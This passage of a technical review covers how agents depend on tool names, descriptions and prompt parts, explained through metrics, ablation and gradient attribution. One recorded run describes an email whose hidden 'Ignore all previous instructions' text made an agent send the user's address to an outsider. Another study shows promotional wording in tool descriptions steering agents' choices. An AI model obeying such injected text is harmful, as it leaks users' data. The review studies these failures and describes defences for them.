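IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log( (n_old + α) / (n_new + α) ) )

The sum runs over K tasks, n_old and n_new count the uses of the old and new names in a task, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means the agent has no overall preference, and a value above 1 means it favours the names from its training.

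Suppose α is 1 and there are two tasks. In the first, the agent uses old names nine times and new names once, which gives (9 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 5. In the second, it makes no calls, which gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. The logarithms are 1.609 and 0, their mean is 0.805, and exp(0.805) is about 2.24, the geometric mean of 5 and 1.

An ordinary average would wrongly give 3 here, and the error can be much larger. Agents tend to stay with whichever name they use first in a task, so the ratios are often extreme. In many BabyAI tasks, GPT-3.5 used the old names 20 times and never used the new ones. In many others, it used a new name once and never used the old ones. One task of each kind gives ratios of 21 and 0.5, which have an ordinary average of 10.75 and a geometric mean of 3.24.

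Because agents may favour whatever comes first in a list, Gu and colleagues ran each test twice, reversing the order of the names the second time. The main text of their paper describes averaging the counts from the two runs before applying the formula, but an appendix describes averaging the two logarithmic scores. These methods can give different results. If a task had 20 old names and no new ones in one run, and one new name and no old ones in the other, averaging the counts would give 7.33 and averaging the logarithms would give 3.24.

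With α set to 1, as in the paper's main results, the highest value is 15.5, for AgentLM-13B on AgentBench's ALFWorld. The value is 9.9 for AgentLM-70B, 1.23 for an untrained Qwen3-14B and 0.96 for GPT-3.5. The only renamed items in this version of ALFWorld are the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which the agent writes before its reasoning and its move. The 15.5 therefore reflects a strong attachment to an output format, not to household verbs such as "take" and "open".

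AgentLM-13B apparently almost never used the new labels, and its exact score of 15.5 mostly reflects the length of the tasks. The score doesn't mean that the agent used the old labels 15 times as often as the new ones. If an agent never uses a new label, the ratio for a task is n_old + 1 when α is 1, so it depends on how many calls the task takes. An agent that used old labels 14.5 times per task and never used new ones would score 15.5 with α = 1, 30 with α = 0.5 and 8.25 with α = 2, close to the reported values of 15.5, 29.8 and 8.3.

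AgentGym's version of ALFWorld renames the household verbs. Interface Reliance there was between 0.99 and 1.03 for untrained models and between 1.1 and 4.4 for trained ones. In SciWorld, values for the trained models ranged from 2.7 to 7.7. Gemma3-12B strongly preferred the synonyms in SciWorld before training, with a value of 0.22, and training raised it to 4.2. In the word game Wordle, all the values stayed close to 1.

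### Preferring a name and coping without it

On AgentBench's WebShop, AgentLM-13B and AgentLM-70B lost nearly all their reward when the old names disappeared. This seems to contradict their Interface Reliance scores of 1.00 and 0.93, which suggest that neither model depends on the old names.

In one test, the prompt includes both names, so the agent may use either, and the old name can help it understand the new one. In the other, the prompt includes only the new name, and the agent has to work out from the description what to write. An agent may therefore have no preference between two names and still fail when one is missing. Conversely, AgentLM-70B strongly preferred the old names in ALFWorld, but without them its score fell only from 50 to 45 with synonyms and to 35 with symbols.

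An Interface Reliance of 1 can have other causes. An agent that always uses the first name on the list will favour the old name in one run and the new name in the other, so the two runs cancel out. A task in which the agent makes no calls also contributes a ratio of 1. The measure can therefore confirm a strong preference, but a value near 1 doesn't show that the agent chose by meaning.

Tajdini and colleagues repeated the WebShop test with AgentLM-7B and confirmed the collapse. Renaming "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" reduced the model's reward from 78.9 to 5.5. When they swapped two names instead, the reward fell to zero. Swapping is a harsher test than using new names because each name now suggests the other action, and only the description is right.

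Tajdini and colleagues' results for meaningless names differ from those of Gu and colleagues. Tajdini and colleagues used software that presents every action under a neutral identifier such as "function_01", and AgentLM-7B still scored 75.7. In PIPE, by Gu and colleagues, replacing the names with symbols lowered the same model's score from 55.2 to 2.4. The reason for this difference is unclear. PIPE's software rejects old names, and a setup that accepted them would hide an agent's failure to adopt new ones. The two studies may also have converted the prompt and earlier turns differently. Until someone compares the setups directly, the WebShop collapse is solid evidence about synonyms but weaker evidence about arbitrary identifiers.

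### How the dependence develops during training

Gu and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-8B through eight epochs (passes through the training data) on the trajectories used to train AgentLM. On database tasks, the score under the original names rose early in training while the scores under both sets of new names fell, and Interface Reliance increased. With further training, the scores under new names recovered and Interface Reliance declined slightly. Someone who chose when to stop training by the original score alone could have picked one of the more brittle versions. Similarly, when Lv and colleagues tested their supervised agent with reworded questions, it became stable only late in training.

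More training doesn't always help. On operating-system tasks, the recovery was weaker and appeared mainly when the new names were meaningless symbols. This suggests that the shortcut is easier to overcome when names have no meaning, although Gu and colleagues conclude the opposite. In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B did clearly worse under new names throughout all eight epochs.

Gu and colleagues attribute the differences in dependence between environments to how much practice an agent gets with each action. With little practice, they argue, a model can memorise phrases more easily than it can learn what each action does. SciWorld has 26 actions and 2,120 training trajectories, while AgentGym's WebShop has two actions and 3,930 trajectories. The two versions of WebShop fit this explanation. AgentBench's version also has two actions but only 351 trajectories, and its agents' performance collapsed,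 although those agents were also older models.

In the weather environment, none of the four trained models averaged more than 0.05 legacy calls per task, and none lost more than 10 points. This doesn't fit the pattern, because the environment has 19 tools and just 311 trajectories and so should produce more memorisation than SciWorld. Its new names may be easy to adopt, since "get_current_temp" becomes "fetch_current_temperature". If so, the choice of synonym matters at least as much as the amount of practice. Nobody has varied the number of actions while holding everything else fixed.

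### Names, descriptions and order in agents without such training

Agents can also follow a tool's name against the user's wishes without having learned that name through trajectory fine-tuning. Tajdini and colleagues tested this by adding a more expensive copy of the correct tool, giving the copy the original name, and renaming the cheaper tool. For a question about the founder of Buddhism, "religion.get_origin" now cost 21 cents per call and "religion.get_origin_1" cost one cent, and the request ended by asking for a cheap option. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 63.7% on the unchanged tools to 24.2% on tests of this kind, which covered both cost and speed. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised these scores to 73.3% and 29.3%, but a large drop remained.

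Replacing the names with neutral identifiers, while keeping the tools in the same order, raised the GRPO-trained model's accuracy on these tests from about 30% to 60%, so the names caused much of its error. The newer Qwen3.5-4B did not have this problem when the request stated a preference. After GRPO training, it scored 84.8% with or without the expensive copy.

Reading the description doesn't guarantee a sensible choice either. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of a tool that differed only in their descriptions and a "1" or "2" at the end of their names. They added a sentence to one description, claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the advertised copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the plain one in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures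 were 66.9% and 8.5%. Combining this sentence with other edits, including a usage example and a claim of 100,000 users, increased the ratio between the two copies to about 12 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 11 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models responded to wording that doesn't describe what the tool does, a weakness that a renaming test would not detect.

The order of the tools also affects which one a model uses. When the two copies had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. Faghih and colleagues therefore tested every edited description in both positions.

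Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked at choices among real services that do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each request ran five times, with every tool coming first once. If P₁ to P₅ are the shares of requests that go to each tool, the bias is

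bias = ½ × ( |P₁ − 1/5| + … + |P₅ − 1/5| )

An even split among the tools gives 0, and always picking the same tool gives 0.8. The same formula applied to the five list positions measures positional bias. Across seven models, bias toward particular tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 and positional bias from 0.17 to 0.50. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the least bias toward particular tools and the most positional bias. Models generally relied more on position when no tool in the group stood out.

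The best predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its name and description matched the wording of the request, and small edits to descriptions shifted which tool was chosen. Blankenstein and colleagues also continued pretraining Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with the details of a single tool. The text contained no rewards for using the tool, but training on it strengthened the model's preference for that tool's provider.

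## Removing parts of the prompt and replaying the decision

Researchers can use ablation to measure how much a goal, a memory or a tool's result influences an agent's actions. They usually take an action the agent has already chosen, remove the part from the prompt, and compute how probable the action would have been without it. These parts have no names to change, so researchers cannot study them with a renaming test, which shows whether an agent depends on the name of an action.

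L(prompt) is the natural logarithm of the probability of the recorded action, given that prompt. If L falls by 0.69, the probability has halved.

### Single removals and replay

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one piece of the prompt at a time and puts it back before removing the next. The score of a piece s is

leave-one-out(s) = L(full prompt) − L(full prompt without s)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies this score to sentences and paragraphs that a model reads before answering a question. Scoring a text with n pieces takes n + 1 passes through the model, one for the full text and one for each removal.

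Leave-one-out measures whether a piece is necessary, but not whether it would be enough by itself. In *The Why Behind the Action*, the researchers therefore give each sentence two scores. If H is the agent's history up to and including the message that contains the sentence, the scores are

drop(s) = L(H) − L(H without s)

hold(s) = L(s alone) − L(H)

The drop score is leave-one-out on a shortened history. The hold score is usually negative, and it comes close to zero if the sentence alone makes the action about as probable as the whole history does. The researchers rank sentences by the sum of the two, in which L(H) cancels out:

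drop(s) + hold(s) = L(s alone) − L(H without s)

A sentence therefore ranks high if the action is more probable given that sentence alone than given everything else.

Before scoring sentences, the researchers find the important messages by replaying the history one component at a time. A component is a single message, such as a user's request, a thought or a tool's result. If Hᵢ is the history up to component i, its temporal gain is

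gain(i) = L(Hᵢ) − L(Hᵢ₋₁)

The gains add up to the total change in L over the replay, so each rise counts only once. They also depend on the order of events. Because L covers the exact text of the action, a component gets credit for supplying text to copy, such as an email address, even if it had no effect on which tool the agent chose.

### Many random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many pieces at once. For each trial, they keep every sentence with a probability of one half and compute the probability p of the original response. They convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1. They then fit a linear model to the results:

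log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in the text and 0 if it didn't. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of sentence i.

A regression with 98 unknown weights would normally need at least 98 trials. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 for a text of 98 sentences about Antarctica, because they used LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works when a response depends on only a few sentences. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to k × log(d), so adding irrelevant sentences requires few extra trials. Single words are harder to score than sentences because a response may depend on many of them, and their effects are less independent.

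Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a prompt, the players are its pieces. If v(S) is the value of a prompt that contains only the set of pieces S, the Shapley value of a piece s is

φ(s) = sum over S of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with s) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain s, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. It equals the average change in v when s is added, taken over every possible order of adding the pieces. With v = L, temporal gain is the change when s is added in just one of those orders, the order in which the events happened.

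### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose a delivery agent has to choose between leaving a parcel at the front door or in the garage. In sentence A of the prompt, the customer reports heavy rain. In sentence B, a weather tool reports the same rain. Sentence C gives the colour of the parcel. The agent chooses the garage with probability 0.8 if the prompt contains A, B or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. The difference in L between these two cases is log(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08.

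| Score for choosing the garage | A: rain, from the customer | B: rain, from the tool | C: colour of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop plus hold | 0 | 0 | −2.08 |
| Temporal gain (order A, B, C) | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Weight in a linear model of the log-odds | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives both rain reports a score of zero, the same as the colour of the box, because the prompt still mentions the rain when either report is removed. Adding the hold score separates the reports from the colour, since each report is enough on its own and the colour is not. Temporal gain credits the customer's report because it came first, and would have credited the tool's result if that had arrived earlier. The Shapley value of A is 1.04, because A adds 2.08 in the half of all orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other half.

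Deleting one report changes nothing, even though the effect is split equally between the two. The linear model wrongly predicts that deleting one would remove half the effect. Fitted to all eight combinations of the sentences, without the LASSO penalty, it predicts that each removal lowers the log-odds by 1.79, but the first removal has no effect and the second lowers them by 3.58. With both reports present, it predicts a probability of 0.91 for the garage, when the actual probability is 0.80. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to become less accurate when many sources contain the same information.

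The best score to use depends on the goal. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt can use leave-one-out to find a sentence that the agent doesn't need, as long as they recalculate the scores after each deletion. Someone investigating where an agent first got an idea would learn more from temporal gain.

Another approach is to look for pieces that matter together. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *JoPA*, do this for single tokens. An earlier version of the paper, *XPrompt* (2024), gives the example of a request for a story about a doctor and "his patient". Removing "doctor" has little effect because the model can infer a doctor from the patient, and the reverse is also true. When a method removes one token at a time, "his" gets the highest score. Chang and colleagues instead look for the set K of k tokens that maximises

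P(output | prompt) − P(output | prompt without K)

A 200-token prompt has about 1.3 million different sets of three tokens, too many to test. The search therefore starts by removing the k tokens with the largest gradients, to which the output's probability seems most sensitive. It then repeatedly swaps a removed token for one still in the prompt, and keeps the swap if the original output becomes less probable.

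In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on news items, removing the three tokens found by this search left the original output with 60% of its probability on average. Removing the top three tokens from a one-at-a-time method left 91%, and removing three at random left 94%. On the other two datasets, the advantage over the one-at-a-time method was about 5 percentage points. The search directly minimises this measured probability, so it should have some advantage, but the model's new answers also differed more from the original ones. The tests used instructions, news items and counselling conversations, not agent prompts. Agent histories may contain even more repetition, since agents often restate what they have read.

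Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a sentence about John is followed by one about Charlie and then one that begins with "He". Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. In an agent's history, deleting a tool's result but leaving the call that produced it creates a sequence that the agent would never normally see. This is a particular problem when comparing agents before and after training, since a fine-tuned agent may do worse simply because the shortened prompt differs from its training template.

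### The number of model calls

| Method | Passes for n pieces | 8 pieces | 98 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Drop plus hold | 2n | 16 | 196 |
| Temporal gain | n | 8 | 98 |
| ContextCite | chosen by the user | 32 | 32 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 256 | about 3 × 10²⁹ |

Some passes take less computation than others. The hold score needs only a very short prompt for each sentence, and temporal gain can reuse the computation for earlier text. Liu and colleagues speed up leave-one-out in a similar way. When they remove the tenth sentence, the first nine are unchanged, so the model can reuse its stored results for them. In theory this halves the computation, and in practice it made the method 1.6 times as fast.

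They also remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. This suggests that important facts rarely appeared twice within a paragraph. If a paragraph had repeated an important fact, as the two rain reports do, each of those sentences would have scored near zero while the paragraph scored high.

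Using a smaller model of the same family to estimate the scores reduced computation the most. Scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter one and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter one. Together, these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. But if the smaller model has not had the same fine-tuning, its scores may not reflect what the fine-tuning changed in the larger one.

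### Explaining recorded agent runs

*The Why Behind the Action* tests its two-stage method on eight agent runs, which the researchers designed to cover both sensible and undesirable behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B generated all eight runs.

In one run, the agent is a family's financial assistant that strongly prefers frugality. The user reports ignoring its advice and buying an expensive gaming laptop, which saved money and helped to earn $800. When the user later asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommends buying it. The user's report about the laptop had the largest temporal gain, and the sentence about earning $800 ranked first among the report's sentences. A later message in which the agent recalled the laptop purchase and reconsidered its values also scored high.

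That later message makes ordinary deletion unreliable. If it stays in the prompt, removing the user's report may change little, because the message already restates the lesson. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with a response that says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on a birth year in the source text, but deleting that year may not change the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. The agent study avoids this problem by cutting off the history after the component being tested. Its sentence scores therefore describe how probable the chair recommendation would have been at an earlier point in the conversation, before the agent had done the reasoning that led to it.

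In another run, a user asked a personal assistant to read the latest email about a project. The email contained hidden instructions, starting with "Ignore all previous instructions", to send the user's Amazon address details to an outsider, and the agent obeyed. The email had the largest temporal gain, and the injected instruction scored far above the sentences around it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test as a defence. It replays each proposed tool call with the commands in outside text weakened, and flags the call if the agent no longer proposes it.

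In one run, which resembles the made-up parcel example, a user reported heavy rain, and the agent updated its memory and then moved the delivery from the front door to the garage. The step with the updated memory had the highest temporal gain, although the user had mentioned the rain first. The memory entries also included a "HIGH" risk level, which the agent's instructions gave as a reason to change the delivery. Temporal gain can therefore be higher for a later statement if it adds something to the earlier one.

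To compare methods, five people marked the sentences in each run that they thought had most likely contributed to the final action, and the researchers kept only the sentences all five marked. A method scored a hit if its top-ranked sentence was one of these. Drop plus hold had a hit rate of 0.94, while leave-one-out and ContextCite both had 0.81. When a match from any of the top three sentences counted as a hit, drop plus hold reached 1.00 and the other two reached 0.94.

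These differences are based on very few cases. The exact hit rates, 0.9375 and 0.8125, equal 15/16 and 13/16. With eight runs, the comparison could have covered only sixteen components, with the methods differing on two of them. The comparison also included only components that temporal gain had already selected, so it doesn't measure how often temporal gain selected the right ones.

A bigger problem is that the people who marked the sentences were guessing what had influenced the model. They could see which sentences gave a good reason for the action, but a model may respond to a repeated word or a familiar format that nobody would mark. Requiring all five people to agree leaves only the most obvious sentences. The hit rates therefore show that the methods find plausible reasons, but not necessarily the real causes.

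### Removing whole tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) calculates Shapley values for an agent's tools instead of for sentences in the prompt. The agent answers the same request several times with different sets of tools. The value of each set is how similar in meaning its answer is to the answer the agent gives with every tool available. The method therefore doesn't need the model's probabilities, but it has to generate a complete answer for each set, which takes more computation than scoring a recorded action.

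With eight tools there are 256 possible sets. Horovicz always tests removing each tool alone, then samples half of the remaining sets at random, which takes about 130 runs of the agent. Sampling half of the sets still requires many runs when there are many tools, because each added tool doubles the number of sets.

The tests used GPT-4o-mini with tools such as a calculator, a stock-price service and a Wikipedia search. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, including an alarm and a music player, the tool that suited the request scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven requests. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original answer by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. This comparison is partly circular because the same removals were used to calculate the scores.

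The scores were also stable over three repetitions, with an average similarity of 0.945 between runs (1 would mean the same relative scores every time). But that test used only three tools. Under the published procedure, every repetition would include the full set and the three single removals, and only two more sets would be drawn at random from the remaining four. The test is therefore weak evidence of how stable the sampling would be with twenty tools.

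Removing a tool takes away both its description and its function. A high score for the calculator means the answer changes when the agent can't use it. It doesn't show whether the agent chose the calculator for its description, its name or its place in the list, which is what the renaming tests examine. To study that, an experimenter would have to change the description but leave the tool working.

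### Removing instructions before and after training

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) compares how removing prompt instructions affects a model before and after reinforcement learning. Tu and Tu used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks, aiming for it to complete each one without using more authority than the task requires. For example, an agent that only has to read a bug report and suggest a fix should not edit any files. The reward included a penalty for using unnecessary authority. The model's prompt described the environment in detail and reminded it to use the least privilege.

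Tu and Tu then tested both models with the full prompt, the same prompt without the wording about least privilege, and a one-line prompt. Each figure is based on 1,648 attempts at 206 tasks. An attempt counts as a safe success if the agent completes the task, gathers the required evidence and never exceeds the authority it needs.

| Prompt | Safe success, untrained | Safe success, trained | Trained: completed with excess authority |
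|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.65% | 97.63% | 0.73% |
| Without least-privilege wording | 60.92% | 97.63% | 0.97% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% | 1.46% |

The one-line prompt lowered the untrained model's safe success by 3.7 points and the trained model's by 0.24. Tu and Tu conclude that the trained model has internalised the behaviour and depends little on the wording, but the result would be the same if training had made the model ignore its instructions. Removing an instruction can show that an agent behaves well without it, but not whether the agent would follow a different one.

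The last column shows that the prompt still had some effect. The trained agent completed the task with excess authority in about 12 attempts under the full prompt and about 24 under the single line. Total task success, which includes these attempts, rose slightly from 98.36% to 98.85%, so the stable safe-success rate does not reflect a small shift toward finishing tasks with too much authority. This is only weak evidence, because the counts are low and each task appears eight times.

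The least-privilege wording also had little influence before training, since removing it lowered the untrained model's score by less than one percentage point. The further drop under the single-line prompt may come from losing practical instructions about the interface, which the trained model had learned by using the interface. Tu and Tu also used the same 206 tasks to pick the best of three training runs. The other two had safe-success rates of about 86%, and the prompt test covers only the run they picked.

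An outside benchmark, ToolPrivBench, offers better evidence on whether such instructions still affect the trained model. It measures how often an agent uses a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Without special instructions, the untrained model did this in 45.2% of cases and the trained model in 45.0%. A prompt that asked for least privilege lowered the rate to 41.2% for the untrained model and 37.9% for the trained one. After training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on this benchmark, the rate was 38.1% without that prompt and 26.7% with it.

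Training therefore made the model respond more strongly to such instructions in an unfamiliar environment, which is evidence that it does not ignore them altogether. The trained behaviour also still depended on the prompt on ToolPrivBench, because the original training made no difference there until the prompt asked for restraint. In the familiar environment, the tools and the form of the tasks may be enough to bring out the trained behaviour. A direct test would keep that environment and change the instruction, for instance by explicitly granting the agent more authority on some tasks, to see whether it uses that authority.

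### Robot policies that ignore their instructions

Researchers have run this kind of test on robots. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. After fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations, many such models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) first reworded the instructions for ten of these models, for example changing "plate" to "the flat surface used for holding food". Success rates fell by an average of 25 percentage points. Fei and colleagues call this effect minor because only background changes did less harm, but it varied widely between models. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, whereas that of OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. OpenVLA-OFT might have understood the new wording,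 picked out a few keywords or ignored the instruction. It is unlikely to have relied on keywords, since some of the rewrites had replaced them.

Fei and colleagues then gave the model an empty instruction. Success stayed about the same on LIBERO's Object tasks, which involve picking up a particular item, and dropped sharply only on the tasks with many steps. Finally, in a scene that contained both items, they changed the goal from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original item. The changed goal shows that the model kept to a default even when the instruction asked for something else, whereas the empty instruction alone could have meant only that the default was sensible.

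Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements as before. When they swapped the dressing bottle for a can of soup, it grasped the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it reached for the empty spot. These are single examples, and the paper is inconsistent about how much wording matters. Its introduction describes severe sensitivity to small paraphrases, while its results describe apparent stability when the instruction changes.

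The benchmark itself may explain much of this. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny shifts in the objects' positions. If each arrangement of objects always came with the same instruction in training, the robot can infer the goal from the image alone. It needs the image anyway to guide its arm, so it can do without the instruction. *LangGap* (2026) points to a related cause in the training data, citing an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

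If this explanation is right, removing the instruction should do most harm where the scene doesn't reveal the task. In LIBERO's Goal tasks, the same objects are used for several goals. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of the model π0, fitted with the paper's own steering method, still succeeded on 96.2% of the Object tasks, 79.0% of the Spatial tasks and 69.4% of the long ones, but on only 5.4% of the Goal tasks. This model evidently used its instructions when the scene didn't identify the goal. Fei and colleagues didn't report such a collapse on the Goal tasks for OpenVLA-OFT, so models may also differ in how much they depend on the instruction.

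Unlike Tu and Tu, these robot studies don't compare the models with their versions before fine-tuning, so they can't show how much of the neglect came from fine-tuning. Newer models do better on reworded instructions. *APT* (2026), a pretraining method meant to improve instruction following, reaches 77.6% on that part of LIBERO-Plus, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for a more recent policy, ABot-M0. Rewording leaves the correct action unchanged, so a robot that ignored its instructions could also score well on this test. *RoboSeed* therefore cautions that its results don't demonstrate understanding of all variations in language.

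## Gradient scores for each part of the prompt, before and after training

Saliency methods use the model's gradients to estimate every token's influence at once, without the repeated passes that ablation needs. They require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply them to closed models such as GPT-4.1.

### The gradient of an action's probability

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, whereas an experimenter can only keep or delete a word. The gradient measures how quickly the action's probability would rise or fall as each number changes. Once the model has computed the probability, a single backward pass, which is also used in training, gives the gradient for every token in the prompt.

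The simplest way to get one score per token is to multiply each number in the embedding by its gradient and add up the products:

gradient × input = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + e_D g_D

Here e₁ to e_D are the numbers in the token's embedding and g₁ to g_D are their gradients. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) derives this score as an approximation to ablation, where removing a token means replacing its embedding with zeros but keeping its position in the text. If the probability changed linearly as the embedding shrank to zero, the score would exactly equal the drop in probability.

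The approximation fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

An agent's action probability p levels off as it approaches 1. Its slope with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Fine-tuning often raises the probability of the actions an agent chooses, so the gradients of that probability may shrink to a small fraction of their former size even if the agent depends on the prompt as much as before.

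### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the gradients along a path to the real input instead of measuring them only at the end. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, which stands for an absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The score of input number i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

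where F is the model's output, such as the probability of an action, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Take F = x₁ · x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and a real input of (1, 1), so that the output is 1 only if both inputs are present. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. At (1, 1) both gradients are 1, so gradient × input gives each input a score of 1. These scores add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1. On the straight path from the baseline to the real input, both inputs equal α, so each gradient is also α, which averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore give each input a score of 1/2.

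Removing either input reduces the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each input a score of 1, as does gradient × input. Both methods correctly predict the effect of removing one input, while integrated gradients divide the total between the inputs without counting any of it twice.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, and they advise checking the match each time. With 20 steps, their formula gives each input in the example 0.525, for a total of 1.05.

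Completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. The paper calls the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective" and argues that integrated gradients are the only path-based method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under different sets of conditions.

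The baseline also affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings for text, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. But no real text has all-zero embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models which predict the next token never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The model in that paper was trained to fill in masked tokens, so its baseline can be the mask token, which appeared in its training inputs.

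The scores are also harder to interpret when an agent chooses from a list, because the probabilities of the allowed actions add up to one even at the baseline. If an agent gives "take clean mug" a probability of 0.20 at the baseline and 0.67 with the real prompt, the scores add up to 0.47 and explain only the increase. If the probability is 0.67 both times, the scores add up to zero, whatever the reason for the agent's default preference.

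### From token scores to scores for prompt parts

Integrated gradients first produces a score for every number in every embedding. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) is a toolkit that can combine these into scores for tokens, words or longer passages. Adding up the scores preserves completeness and the sign, which shows whether a token raised or lowered the probability. In their translation experiments, Sarti and colleagues instead used the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which is never negative. For example, scores of 0.3 and −0.3 add up to 0 but have an L2 norm of about 0.42.

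The gradient norm is never negative, so a token that made the action less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering models, depends on the sign of each token's score to separate tokens that favour a desired answer from those that favour an undesired one.

The next step combines the tokens of each prompt part. In the kitchen prompt from the household game, the goal has 3 words, the list of actions has 21, the observation has 59 and the inventory has 4. These counts are in words rather than tokens. The scores below are made up.

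| Prompt part | Words | Average score per word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 3 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| Possible actions | 21 | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| Observation | 59 | 0.005 | 0.295 |
| Inventory | 4 | 0.020 | 0.080 |

The goal ranks first and the observation last when each part's scores are averaged over its words, but the observation ranks first and the goal third when the scores are summed. Summing favours long parts because each extra word can add to the total, while averaging favours short ones because a long part usually contains many words that hardly matter, such as the remark about leaning on a secret button. The sum is suited to estimating how much of the change in probability comes from the observation as a whole, and the average to estimating how much a typical word in it contributes.

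Software defaults also differ. Interpreto's *integrated gradients* page lists the mean as the default for combining tokens into words or sentences, whereas Inseq's *aggregation functions* default to the score with the largest absolute value in a passage. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use total scores to compare an agent's prompt with its written reasoning. They argue that the prompt has more influence partly because it is longer, so correcting for length would hide part of what they want to measure.

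### Saliency maps of a text-game agent

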